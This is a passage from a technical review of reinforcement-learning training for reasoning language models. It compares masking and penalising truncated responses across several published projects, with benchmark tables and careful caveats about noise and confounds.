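In a separate experiment with the same starting model, He et al. compared a run with a 16,000-token limit throughout with one limited to 8,000 tokens until step 540 and 16,000 after that. Both levelled off at around 60% on AIME 2024. The second run caught up within about 500 steps of the switch and saved roughly 100 hours of training over 1,000 steps.

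The released models are consistent with this. Skywork-OR1-7B also started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but its training skipped the 8,000-token stage and went from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. It scored 70.2% on AIME 2024 and 54.6% on AIME 2025, compared with 69.8% and 52.3% for the mathematics model. Its training also differed in other ways, including a single update per batch, so the two-point gap on AIME 2025 can't be attributed to the mathematics model's 8,000-token stage.

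These comparisons show that a short length limit followed by a longer one does about as well as a longer limit from the start. Because every run scored truncated responses as wrong, the comparisons don't show how penalising compares with masking over a whole training schedule. To test that, Skywork would have had to continue the masked models into the 16,000-token stage and see whether they overtook the unmasked one, and the paper describes no such run.

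Other projects have seen responses shrink and regrow, but mostly with masking or a similar method. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) trained for 1,200 steps with a 16,000-token limit, then raised it to 32,000, after which responses lengthened considerably. It discarded unfinished samples, so its first stage never penalised truncation directly. A run at 32,000 tokens from the start was competitive but slower to train. *FastCuRL* (2025) deliberately alternates between compressing and extending the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, hypothesising that each cycle removes redundant steps and keeps the essential ones.

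In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, an 8,000-token stage cut the average response from over 5,000 tokens to around 4,000 and temporarily lowered accuracy on AIME 2025. The 16,000-token stage that followed reached 56.7%, compared with 51.8% when NVIDIA skipped the short stage. The later stages built on a first stage with masking, so this too is evidence for short limits and not for penalties. The drop in length also suggests that responses can shrink under a tight limit even when truncated ones add nothing to the loss. Mask-after would have that effect, as would any tendency for shorter attempts to be right more often.

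An, Xie and colleagues, in *POLARIS*, are more cautious about multi-stage training. They used it for their released models, one based on Qwen3-4B and the other on the same DeepSeek model as Skywork's, but they warn that shortening responses in the first stage is risky. They advise anyone with enough computing power to start at the maximum length the model's developers recommend. They also report that a recipe with surprising gains on a 1.5-billion-parameter model brought marginal gains or even a decline on Qwen3. This may have been due more to overly easy training problems than to response length.

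Skywork's starting model may have been well suited to a truncation penalty. Its responses on AIME could be shortened by more than half without losing accuracy, so the penalty could remove a lot of padding before it cut useful reasoning. A model with less padding would lose useful reasoning much sooner, and Skywork's experiments don't show whether that reasoning would return when the length limit was raised.

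## AceReason-Nemotron's test of masking at four length limits

Masking might be worthwhile despite its drawbacks if it left a model better able to use a larger token limit after training. The Berkeley group Agentica and the company Together AI credited it with this benefit when they released DeepCoder-14B-Preview, a programming model, in April 2025. Two months later, NVIDIA published a more careful test. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model at four response-length limits, with and without masking, and found that masking helped at the shortest limit and hurt at the longest. When NVIDIA gave the final models twice their training limit, the one that had finished its training without masking still scored higher.

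### DeepCoder's scores at 64,000 tokens

DeepCoder started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a larger relative of the model that Skywork used. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained it on about 24,000 programming problems, with a limit of 16,000 tokens for the first 180 steps and 32,000 after that. They took the mask from DAPO but not the length penalty. The model card, Agentica's *DeepCoder 14B Preview*, credits the mask with DeepCoder's ability to use 64,000 tokens after training with at most 32,000. It supports this with scores on LiveCodeBench v5, a set of recent programming-contest problems:

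| Model | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | 45.6 | 57.9 | 60.6 |
| The model it started from | 50.2 | 53.0 | 53.0 |

DeepCoder gained 2.7 points from the last doubling of the budget, while the starting model gained nothing. But the card has no scores for a DeepCoder trained without masking. The two models in the table differ by an entire course of reinforcement learning, any part of which could have produced the gain. A control would have been expensive, since the run took two and a half weeks on 32 H100 GPUs.

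The gain is also hard to interpret as a measure of long reasoning, because a model can benefit from extra tokens only if some of its responses were unfinished at the old limit. DeepCoder evidently had such responses at 32,000 tokens. The starting model may have finished nearly everything by then, or its unfinished responses may have been loops that would never have ended. At 16,000 tokens, DeepCoder scored 4.6 points below the starting model, which Agentica attributes to truncation of DeepCoder's longer responses.

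### Four limits, with and without the mask

NVIDIA started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is also the base of Skywork's starting model. Before any reinforcement learning, NVIDIA trained the model to imitate 2.2 million solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, which brought its score on AIME 2024 to 62.0%. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with one update per batch and averaged the loss over tokens.

The mathematics training had four stages, with limits of 8,000, 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000 tokens. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* compares two runs at each stage, one with masking and one that gave truncated responses a negative reward. NVIDIA tested the resulting models on AIME with a 32,000-token limit.

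| Training limit | Effect of masking on AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | clear benefit |
| 16,000 | smaller benefit |
| 24,000 | almost no difference |
| 32,000 | loss of 1.2 points on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 |

NVIDIA attributes the trend to noise, much as DAPO's team did. About 30% of responses exceeded the limit at the start of the 8,000-token stage, so penalising them added noise to a large part of each update. Longer limits cut off fewer responses, which left less noise for the mask to remove.

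At 8,000 tokens, masking probably limited the drop in accuracy rather than raising accuracy. NVIDIA's standard 8,000-token stage, which presumably used the mask, lowered the model's score from 62.0% to 61.3% on AIME 2024 and from 48.4% to 44.6% on AIME 2025 over 1,200 steps. NVIDIA kept the stage because the next one went better after it.

An advantage at the end of the 8,000-token stage may not last. In a separate experiment, NVIDIA ran that stage for 1,200, 1,600 or 2,300 steps and then continued each model at 16,000 tokens. The longest run was 1.9 points ahead of the shortest on AIME 2024 when the first stage ended. After the second stage, it was only 0.8 points ahead on AIME 2024 and was 1.9 points behind on AIME 2025. The advantage from masking could fade in the same way, but NVIDIA didn't test this because it didn't continue the unmasked 8,000-token model into the next stage.

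The trend may also reflect the test limit, which was always 32,000 tokens. A 12,000-token response counted as a failure in the first training stage but was acceptable in the test. In the last stage, any response long enough to be penalized would also have failed the test. Masking should therefore look better at short training limits even if the truncation rate were the same in every stage.

NVIDIA also tested the final-stage models with 64,000 tokens, twice their training limit. The 16,000-token models had the same headroom in the standard test. Masking helped a little in the 16,000-token stage but not in the final one, so headroom can't be the whole explanation. The lower truncation rate in the final stage probably matters, and perhaps also a higher share of loops among the responses that reach 32,000 tokens.

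The training problems also changed between stages. The first stage used relatively simple problems, most of which DeepSeek-R1 solves in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, while the third used about 2,500 hard ones. The paired runs within each stage can be compared fairly, but the trend across stages reflects harder problems and a better model as well as the length limit.

### The final stage against DeepCoder's claim

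NVIDIA gives exact scores for the two models from the 32,000-token stage. It averages the AIME scores over 64 answers per question and the LiveCodeBench scores over eight.

| Final stage | Tokens in the test | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 32,000 | 70.2 | 62.3 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Unmasked | 32,000 | 71.4 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 48.0 |
| Masked | 64,000 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 45.7 |
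| Unmasked | 64,000 | 73.0 | 64.8 | 54.5 | 48.7 |

The masked model improved on every test when it had 64,000 tokens, as DeepCoder did, but so did the unmasked model. A model can therefore learn to use more tokens than its training limit even if its last training stage penalises truncation. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* notes that this conflicts with DeepCoder's conclusion.

The masked model gained more from the extra tokens than the unmasked model on three of the four tests, but it still scored lower on all four. On AIME 2025, for example, it gained 2.2 points and the unmasked model gained 1.3. A simpler explanation than improved long reasoning is that the masked model had more unfinished responses at 32,000 tokens, and so had more to gain from a higher limit.

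NVIDIA attributes the unmasked model's lead to concise responses, more of which fit within 32,000 tokens. This is consistent with the AIME results, where the gap shrank from 1.2 points to 0.6 and 0.3 when both models had a higher limit. But if length were the only problem, doubling the limit should also have narrowed the gap on LiveCodeBench v6, which was 2.9 points at 32,000 tokens and 3.0 at 64,000. Perhaps the penalty also discouraged loops and dead ends that a higher limit wouldn't have fixed, but NVIDIA has no experiment on this.

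These results weaken DeepCoder's claim without refuting it. DeepCoder is twice the size of NVIDIA's model and was trained on programming problems, whereas NVIDIA's final stage used only mathematics. More importantly, NVIDIA's unmasked model had already been trained with masking for three stages. If a model learns to reason at length during those stages, both final models had already learned to do so.

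### How far the result reaches

NVIDIA started both runs of each later stage from the previous stage's masked model, because masking had performed best up to then. The study therefore has no model trained without masking from start to finish.

This could have favoured the unmasked run in the last stage. After three stages without a direct penalty for running over the limit, a model may have learned to pad its responses, and the first penalised stage can trim that padding with little harm. A model penalised from the start would have less to trim. The experiment supports the schedule that NVIDIA recommends, with masking early and a penalty late, but it doesn't show that penalising truncation throughout would do better than masking throughout.

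The gaps of 1.2 and 0.6 points are also small and could easily be sampling noise. NVIDIA reports a standard deviation of 0.7 points for an AIME 2024 score averaged over 64 answers, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.0 point for the difference between two such scores.

The LiveCodeBench v6 result is more reliable. The version used here has about 175 problems, judging by the problem counts in *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a later NVIDIA paper. With eight answers per problem, the standard error of the difference is at most 1.9 points, and the gap of about three points appeared in two separate tests.

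The unmasked model scores higher in all eight comparisons, but all eight compare the same two models. A second pair of training runs might give different results, and NVIDIA reports no repeats. A cautious reading is that masking at 32,000 tokens did not help and may have lowered code scores by a few points.

### The disagreement with Skywork at 8,000 tokens

With the same 8,000-token training limit, Skywork found that models trained with and without masking were equally accurate when tested with 32,000 tokens. NVIDIA also tested with 32,000 tokens, so the token limit at test time can't explain why the results differ. Neither team investigated the cause, and what follows is conjecture.

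The most plausible explanation is the difference in starting models. Skywork's model could shorten its AIME responses by more than half without losing accuracy, whereas NVIDIA's lost accuracy on AIME 2025 as its responses became shorter. If NVIDIA's model had less padding, penalizing overlong responses would have started to cut useful reasoning sooner, and masking them would have preserved more of that reasoning.

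The choice of test may matter nearly as much. NVIDIA's 8,000-token stage lowered the score by only 0.7 points on AIME 2024, compared with 3.8 on AIME 2025. Skywork compared its masks on AIME 2024, so it might have missed a real difference between them.

The difficulty of the training problems could favor either masking or penalizing truncated responses. The penalty takes effect more often on simple problems, because more groups contain a correct answer. But an overlong response to a simple problem is also more likely to be padding, which should be penalized.

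Timing is another possible explanation. Accuracy in NVIDIA's 8,000-token stage fell for roughly 600 steps before it recovered, so a comparison made during the dip could give quite different results from one made later.

The type of mask is a weaker explanation, because Skywork tried both mask-before and mask-after, and neither beat the unmasked run at 32,000 tokens. NVIDIA says only that its masked run left out the whole sample without a reward, which could describe either type.

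### What NVIDIA did next

In December 2025, Wang and colleagues applied the schedule to larger models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They trained the models on one subject after another, and the mathematics training for the 8-billion-parameter models had three stages.

The first stage used the mask with a 24,000-token limit. At the start, 30% to 50% of responses were incomplete, and the team feared that scoring them as zero would cause a sharp drop in accuracy. The truncation rate fell to around 15% within about 100 steps, even though truncated responses weren't penalized directly. The rate had risen in Skywork's mask-before run, so NVIDIA may have used mask-after, but the paper doesn't specify which.

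The second stage raised the limit to 32,000 tokens and gave truncated responses a reward of 0. By then only 5% to 10% of responses were incomplete. The team now wanted responses to fit the limit, and the penalty served that aim.

After that stage the models still didn't make full use of the 64,000 tokens they had in tests, and accuracy on the hardest AIME problems stayed below 30%. DeepCoder's developers hoped masking would prevent this kind of underuse. Wang and colleagues addressed it by adding a third stage at 40,000 tokens, again without a mask, and accuracy on those problems rose from 30% to 40%. They didn't run a masked version for comparison, so masking might have worked as well. Their result does show that a longer limit can encourage longer reasoning even when truncated responses still score zero.

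The same project left the mask off at a much shorter limit, 12,000 tokens, in a stage that trained the models on general requests with a learned reward model as the judge. Unfinished reasoning typically got a low score, which the team wanted because it encouraged shorter responses. After this stage, the main 8-billion-parameter model had improved from 72.8% to 75.0% on AIME 2025 and from 56.7% to 67.2% on LiveCodeBench v6, in tests that allowed 64,000 tokens. A penalty at a short limit therefore doesn't always damage long reasoning. However, the prompts contained no contest mathematics or programming, so the penalty may rarely have applied to the kind of reasoning those tests need.

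NVIDIA's next model departed from the pattern. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, trained a model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any one token. The settings that the two papers report include these:

| Project and stage | Response limit | Truncated responses |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade 8B, mathematics | 24,000 | masked |
| Nemotron-Cascade 8B, mathematics | 32,000, then 40,000 | scored as 0 |
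| Nemotron-Cascade 14B, mathematics | 28,000 | masked |
| Nemotron-Cascade 14B, mathematics | 40,000 | scored as 0 |
| Nemotron-Cascade, programming | 44,000 to 56,000 | scored as 0 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2, following instructions | 49,000 | scored as 0 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2, programming | 118,000 | masked |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that masking stops helping as the limit grows. Yang and colleagues give no reason for it. They trained this stage on 3,500 very difficult problems and wanted the model to learn from long attempts, so truncation may have been common even at 118,000 tokens. That would suggest the truncation rate matters more than the limit itself, but they don't report the rate.

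The entry could also be a mistake, since the paper is inconsistent elsewhere. Its list of settings shows masking on for the human-preference and long-context stages, but the text says both ran without it. The inconsistency matters for the long-context stage, which Yang and colleagues stopped after about 30 steps because responses began to lengthen rapidly. If the mask was on, this would be an example of the growth in length that critics of masking predict, but if it was off, responses grew despite the penalty for overlong ones.

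## Repetition among truncated responses in rStar2-Agent and "Tricks or Traps"

DAPO's argument for masking depends on many truncated responses containing good reasoning that hit the length limit. If most of them are loops instead, penalizing them usefully discourages repetition. Two papers from August 2025 reached nearly opposite conclusions about masking's effect. In rStar2-Agent, Microsoft found that masking made truncation more common, and suspected that this was because loops went unpenalized. In "Tricks or Traps", a team mostly from Alibaba found that masking made repetition less common among truncated responses.

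### Microsoft's failed trial

*rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems using Python. The model writes some reasoning, runs a program, reads the output and continues. It scored 80.6% on AIME 2024 after only 510 training steps. Training limited responses to 8,000 tokens for the first 300 steps and 12,000 after that.

The team tried DAPO's mask early in development. It brought no benefit and increased the share of overlong rollouts. They suggest this happened because many of these rollouts were repetitive and, without negative feedback, the model had no signal to stop. They went back to penalising truncated rollouts.

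The evidence is thin because the paper describes the trial in a single paragraph, with no curve, truncation rates or count of repetitive responses. Shang and colleagues offer loops only as "one possible reason", and they warn readers not to conclude that the methods they abandoned are inherently ineffective. They say the filter discards truncated rollouts entirely, which suggests mask-before. Mask-before also raised truncation in Skywork's experiment, though not necessarily through loops.

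With the penalty in place, the truncation rate rose above 10% several times during the 8,000-token stage and came back down without any change to the limit. The team plausibly credits the penalty, but another part of their recipe also favoured short responses. For each problem, they sampled 32 rollouts and trained on 16. They chose failed rollouts at random but preferred correct ones with few coding errors and clean formatting. In a separate comparison, this selection led to much shorter responses than plain GRPO with the same tools. The selection may also have helped bring the truncation rate down, and there is no masked run for comparison.

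The contents of the truncated rollouts probably also changed during the stage. At the start, responses averaged about 1,000 tokens, so one that reached 8,000 was quite likely to be stuck. By the end, they averaged 4,000, the truncation rate had settled near 10%, and scores had stopped improving. The team decided the limit was now holding the model back and raised it to 12,000. Over the next 85 steps, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 77.0% on AIME 2024, but only from 64.2% to 64.8% on AIME 2025. If the team was right about the limit, some of the rollouts it penalised late in the first stage were sound.

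*LiteResearcher* (2026) provides more direct evidence of loops in another model that uses tools, a web-research agent. A dominant failure among the agent's wrong answers was repeating the same search or reopening the same page until the tokens ran out. As these loops became rarer during training, the truncation rate fell from about 28% to 2%. A model that reasons without tools can't get stuck this way, so these figures may not apply to it.

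### Masking at 8,000 and 20,000 tokens

In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested several popular training techniques separately in the same software. For masking, they used the base version of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a version that had already gone through Qwen's own post-training. They compared length limits of 8,000, 16,000 and 20,000 tokens and tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks.

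They report the results as curves and discuss the two extremes:

| Response limit | Effect of masking on accuracy | Effect on response length |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | substantial benefit | shorter |
| 20,000 | much smaller benefit | longer than without masking |

NVIDIA found the same trend in accuracy with a different starting model, which makes the trend more believable than either result alone would.

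Liu and colleagues attribute the trend to the kind of responses truncated at each limit. At 20,000 tokens, they found that truncated responses were often repetitive or never terminated, so masking mostly removed responses that were of little use for training. At 8,000 tokens, more of the truncated responses were long but orderly. This supports DAPO's noise argument when the limit is tight but weakens it when the limit is generous. DAPO used a limit of 20,480 tokens, though with a model four times the size.

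The shorter responses at 8,000 tokens are harder to explain, because masking removes a penalty on long ones. The team writes that the mask encourages concise answers but doesn't explain how. They may be comparing the 8,000-token runs with the 20,000-token ones, in which case the shorter responses aren't surprising.

"Tricks or Traps" recommends masking for tasks that need short or medium-length reasoning and expects little benefit on tasks that need very long reasoning. It leaves masking out of its own recipe, Lite PPO, arguing that masking typically restricts small models' ability to write long, complex outputs. That argument is hard to reconcile with the longer responses the paper reports at 20,000 tokens.

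### Counting the loops

To measure repetition, Liu and colleagues searched backwards from the point where each response was cut off. If the amount of repeated text exceeded a set threshold, they counted the response as unable to stop. The "repeat ratio" is the share of truncated responses counted this way. In the model that had already been post-trained, the ratio rose gradually during training without a mask, but dropped significantly and stayed low with one. The text gives the direction of these changes but no numbers.

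This result may still be consistent with Microsoft's explanation, because the repeat ratio doesn't account for how many responses were truncated. Suppose an unmasked run truncates 100 of every 1,000 responses, of which 60 are loops, and a masked run truncates 200, of which 70 are loops. The repeat ratio falls from 60% to 35%, even though loops have become more common. Something like this could have happened at 20,000 tokens, where masking made responses longer and so probably pushed more non-repetitive ones over the limit. The number of loops per 1,000 responses would be a better measure.

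A detail in the appendix to *Tricks or Traps?* could explain why repetition grew without the mask. Weaker models sometimes reached the right answer and then kept writing aimlessly until they hit the limit, and the checker still gave them a reward of 1. Training without a mask therefore made some of these overlong responses more likely, and masking would have removed that reward. In Microsoft's set-up, truncated rollouts counted as failures, so masking removed a penalty instead. This difference alone could make masking reduce loops in one project and increase them in the other, though neither team tested it. If it is the cause, developers could fix the problem without a mask by giving no reward to responses that don't end by themselves.

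In programming, it is fairly common for a truncated response to already contain an answer. When *GVS5H* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, 150 of 500 responses hit the 128,000-token limit. Only 35 of the 500 contained no code, so at least 115 of the truncated responses contained some, and many of the truncated responses held a complete solution.

The definition of a loop also matters. When Shang and colleagues used a detector of repeated word sequences to select fewer repetitive rollouts among the correct ones, the model's reasoning scores got worse. The detector had flagged useful work, such as two similar programs run with different inputs to check a result. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used a looser test, which counts a response as looping if it has more than 20 self-correction phrases or more than 10% duplicate paragraphs. It classed 56.8% of Qwen3-8B's responses on AIME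 2025 as loops, and these were right more often than the rest (25.9% against 16.1%). After one form of reinforcement learning, looping responses were right less often than the rest (24.2% against 53.4%). A penalty based on this test would have applied to the more accurate group of responses before that training and the less accurate group after it.

Even a real loop can begin with sound reasoning. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* describes a small model that started a contest problem sensibly, counted the possible pairings correctly, and then repeated one statement endlessly. When the researchers gave the text before the final loop to its larger teacher model, the teacher made substantial progress. GRPO would have applied a penalty for the loop to the good opening as well. That may do little harm if other rollouts on the problem begin the same way and succeed, since their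 positive advantages would reinforce the opening.

### Continuing a response past the limit

Both teams think many truncated responses are repetitive, but they disagree about whether training on them helps. Liu and colleagues think masking prevents useless updates from responses that would never have ended, whereas the Microsoft team thinks the model learns to stop from those updates.

A developer could test this by saving the truncated rollouts from a training run, letting the same model continue each one to perhaps four times the length limit, and scoring the results. Responses that then reach a correct answer were sound but too long for the limit, while those still repeating themselves at the end were stuck in loops. This would replace guesses about what truncated rollouts contain, and repeating the test every hundred steps or so would show how the mix changes.

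It wouldn't settle which treatment is better, though. To find out, the developer would need to compare a run that masks every truncated rollout with one that masks only those that succeed when continued and penalises the rest. If loops became rarer across all rollouts in the second run, Microsoft's reading would be right. The test would take a lot of compute, and *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) uses a substitute that needs much less, a mask that excludes responses with repetitive endings.

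The closest published experiment seems to be in *ESPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which stops a rollout early when it appears to be failing. The method keeps a running total of how far the sampled tokens depart from the model's most likely ones. When that total is high compared with the critic's predicted reward, it stops the rollout and assigns a reward of −1. To check for mistaken stops, the team let rollouts continue past the stopping point, left the extra tokens out of the update, and scored the final answers.

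On average, 2.7% of rollouts were stopped but would have given a correct answer. ESPO aimed to stop 25% of rollouts, so if it hit that target, at most about 11% of the stopped ones would have been correct. The figure can't be applied to ordinary truncation, because ESPO selects rollouts that look like failures and a length limit doesn't. The continued rollouts were also limited to 8,192 tokens, so any that needed more wouldn't have counted as correct.

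Raising the limit and sampling new responses gives a rougher indication. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a 256-token limit cut off every rollout in a training run on Countdown, a small arithmetic puzzle. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tested a model on its training problems at two limits, and *GVS5H* did the same with its programming tasks.

| Source | Change in limit | Change in truncation rate |
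|---|---|---|
| *What Broke & Why* | 256 to 1,024 | 100% to about 3% |
| *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* | 1,024 to 5,120 | 9.6% to 3.2% |
| *GVS5H* | 128,000 to 250,000 | 30% to 25% |

On Countdown, nearly all the truncated responses only needed a higher length limit. Neither masking nor penalising them could have helped, because no group contained a successful response. In the programming test, nearly doubling a very large limit removed only about a sixth of the truncations and raised the pass rate from 66.8% to 70.0%. Most of the truncated responses in that test were either looping or very far from finished.

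The middle row shows that a response that can finish may still be wrong. Two thirds of the truncations disappeared, but the set of problems counted as hard changed no more than it did between two tests at the same limit.

### Truncating responses on purpose

Truncation can also be a deliberate training signal. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) noticed that responses grew longer during training even on problems that gave GRPO no signal because the model already solved them every time. They attribute this to habits learned on hard problems, such as stopping to double-check, spreading to easy ones.

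Their remedy, Dynamic Outlier Truncation, acts only on groups in which every rollout is right. It computes the mean $\mu_L$ and standard deviation $\sigma_L$ of the response lengths and sets a cutoff:

$$T = \lfloor \mu_L + 3\sigma_L \rfloor$$

The rule cuts any response at least 32 tokens over the cutoff back to $T$ tokens and scores it again. A response that has lost its final answer then counts as wrong, so the group provides a training signal. With 32 rollouts, as in the team's experiments, and one that fails after the cut, the failed rollout gets an advantage of −√31 (about −5.57) and each of the others gets +0.18. Mask-after would keep only the small positive advantages, and mask-before would leave no signal. The rule also needs fairly large groups, because in a group of ten or fewer no response can be more than three standard deviations above the mean.

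Wu and colleagues tested variants of the method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using AIME 2024 and problems from AMC, an easier US contest:

| Variant | AIME 2024 (%) | Tokens | AMC (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers cut in all-correct groups | 52.2 | 5,151 | 80.6 | 3,140 |
| No outliers cut | 51.5 | 6,879 | 81.3 | 4,851 |
| Outliers cut in every group | 47.8 | 5,071 | 79.7 | 3,014 |

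The method cut fewer than 0.5% of responses during training, but the resulting model used 25% fewer tokens on AIME and 35% fewer on AMC, at about the same accuracy. So a few well-chosen truncations can make a model's responses much shorter, provided they stay in the loss. The effect is smaller than the paper's headline reductions suggest, because most of the drop from the starting model's average of 15,498 tokens on AIME also occurred in training with an 8,000-token limit and no outlier cuts.

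The last row shows that accuracy on AIME fell by more than four points when the team also cut outliers on problems that the model sometimes failed. Training collapsed when they lowered the cutoff to one or two standard deviations above the mean. A long response in an all-correct group is very likely to be padded, because the model has solved the same problem many times in far fewer tokens. A fixed response limit, however, applies to every problem, including those where the model has no shorter solution.

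Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied ESPO's stopping rule. On AIME 2024, plain PPO scored 45.3%, ESPO scored 46.3%, and stopping rollouts at random at the same rate as ESPO scored 42.4%. These are single runs and the gaps are small, but the order is what we would expect from DAPO's noise argument if the random stops cut off sound reasoning as well as bad. Removing the −1 for stopped rollouts also lowered ESPO's score, to 43.7%, and made training rollouts about 7% longer. That variant differs from masking because the stopped rollouts stayed in the loss.

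Keeping unfinished attempts can help in software engineering too. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) trained agents to fix bugs and stopped unpromising attempts early. When a language model judged which attempts to stop, the agent solved 26.0% of the test problems if the stopped attempts stayed in the GRPO group and 23.4% if the researchers left them out.

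## Partial masking in MicroCoder-GRPO's code training

Most of the projects described so far masked either every truncated response or none. In March 2026, a team mainly from Microsoft Research and the University of Cambridge tried masking only some truncated responses as part of MicroCoder-GRPO, a method for training models to write code. The more responses the team masked, the longer the model's responses became, but final accuracy was highest with the partial mask.

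### Which truncated responses the mask covers

*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* sets the advantage of rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ as follows:

$$A_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |y_i| = L_{\max},\ y_i \text{ is not incorrect},\ y_i \text{ does not end in repetition, and } u_i < \rho \\[4pt] \dfrac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

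Here $L_{\max}$ is the response limit, $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\rho$ is the share of eligible responses to mask. The rule computes the advantages before setting some to zero, so it is a form of mask-after.

The condition "not incorrect" makes sense for code because a truncated response may already contain a complete program. If that program fails its tests, the response keeps its negative advantage. The mask can apply to a response with no finished answer or to one whose program passes. Masking a passing program removes a reward, as the mask in "Tricks or Traps" would have.

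A response counts as repetitive if its last 128 tokens match the 128 before them. Taken literally, this test misses most loops, because the two blocks match only if the loop's length divides evenly into 128. The test catches a single repeated token or a repeated 32-token line, but not a repeated 30-token line. Unless the team's code allows looser matches, many looping responses will avoid the penalty.

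Masking eligible responses at random weakens their penalty without removing it. Ignoring PPO's clipping, the average update with $\rho$ at 0.3 is the same as if every eligible response stayed in the loss with its advantage reduced by 30%.

### Longer responses, then falling accuracy

The team compared no mask, a complete mask and the conditional mask at several rates, and presented the results as curves. By default, they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model, with an 8,000-token limit and eight rollouts per problem.

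Higher masking rates made responses grow faster and settle closer to the length limit. With a complete mask, accuracy rose quickly and then declined. With lower rates, it improved for longer and peaked higher. The conditional mask finished with better accuracy than either extreme, and its training was more stable.

Masking 30% of eligible responses made length grow about as fast as masking everything. This is surprising because, by the same single-weight calculation used for Skywork's masks, a 30% mask leaves at least 70% of the pressure against truncation in place. Perhaps the penalty was only just strong enough to hold length back, so a small reduction let responses grow. The similarity could also be due to chance, since each setting was run only once.

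More masking also reduced diversity, which the team measured as the share of distinct four-token sequences across eight responses to a problem. Some of that drop may be due to length, since longer texts tend to reuse more phrases.

The growth in length may itself have contributed to the later decline in accuracy. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compared models trained with length penalties of different strengths and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. The best version of Qwen3-4B-Base trained with a length penalty scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with responses of about 6,600 tokens, while the version trained without one scored 19.5% with responses averaging over 12,000 tokens. In many of the tests, the accuracy of the most common answer to a problem kept improving as responses got longer, but individual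 answers varied more.

### How much the mask adds to test scores

The main experiments used a tighter limit of 4,000 tokens. These are the scores on LiveCodeBench v6, averaged over four attempts per problem:

| Model | Test limit | Before training | GRPO | DAPO | MicroCoder-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4,000 | 16.1 | 19.3 | 20.4 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 8,000 | 16.1 | 19.3 | 20.4 | 24.0 |
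| Qwen3 4B | 4,000 | 34.1 | 35.6 | 35.9 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8,000 | 34.7 | 36.3 | 36.3 | 38.7 |

An 8-billion-parameter model trained with a 16,000-token limit scored 35.4 with GRPO, 36.9 with DAPO and 39.3 with MicroCoder-GRPO. The paper's headline gain of 17.6% is the relative increase from 20.4 to 24.0 in the second row.

The DAPO baseline includes only part of the original DAPO recipe. The paper describes it as GRPO with Clip-Higher and no KL penalty. *Scaling Data Difficulty* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper about the problems used for training, describes DAPO the same way. Neither description mentions overlong filtering or the soft punishment, so the baseline probably scored truncated responses as ordinary failures.

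MicroCoder-GRPO shares both of those changes. It also adds the conditional mask and a rule that sets the sampling temperature according to how varied the model's responses are. Its gain over DAPO could therefore come from the mask, the temperature rule or both, and the table of scores has no row for the mask alone. The separate masking comparison suggests that the mask helped, but its curves don't show how many of the 2.9 points in the first row came from the mask.

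That 2.9-point difference is also not much larger than sampling noise. Each score averages roughly 700 answers, so the standard error of the difference is at most about 2.2 points. All three models improved, which makes the result more believable.

Li, Lv and colleagues gained 4.4 points on the same benchmark by training the 4-billion-parameter model on their harder problems instead of DeepCoder's, using DAPO and an 8,000-token limit in both runs. The choice of problems may therefore matter more than the treatment of truncated responses.

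The scores provide little evidence that masking prepares a model for a larger budget. Doubling the test limit raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score by only 0.7 points. Its score on easy problems fell from 73.3 to 70.9, which must be noise, because a higher limit can't make a response worse if it had already finished. The GRPO and DAPO versions of this model scored the same at both limits in every difficulty class, so evidently their responses rarely needed more than 4,000 tokens.

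Another experiment in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* contradicts Skywork's finding that responses recover after a stage with a short limit. A small initial limit reduced response length and diversity, and after enough training the model recovered very little when the team raised the limit. These runs used the team's version of DAPO by default, so truncated responses probably counted as failures.

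Different starting models may explain the disagreement. Skywork's model had a lot of padding to remove, while a Qwen3 model that begins with shorter responses has less. The experiment had no masked version, so masking might not have prevented the damage.

### Why masking can lengthen responses

*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to calculate whether a GRPO group favours longer or shorter responses. Its training method, also called Cliff, uses a second model to find the first mistake in each wrong rollout, so that the reasoning before the mistake receives little of the penalty.

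At each position, a model either writes another token or ends its response. Making another token more likely makes ending there less likely. Han and colleagues therefore add up the advantages of all the ordinary tokens in a group and subtract the advantages of the end-of-sequence tokens. They call the result the length mass, $\Phi$. A finished rollout of $|y_i|$ tokens has $|y_i| - 1$ ordinary tokens and one end token, so

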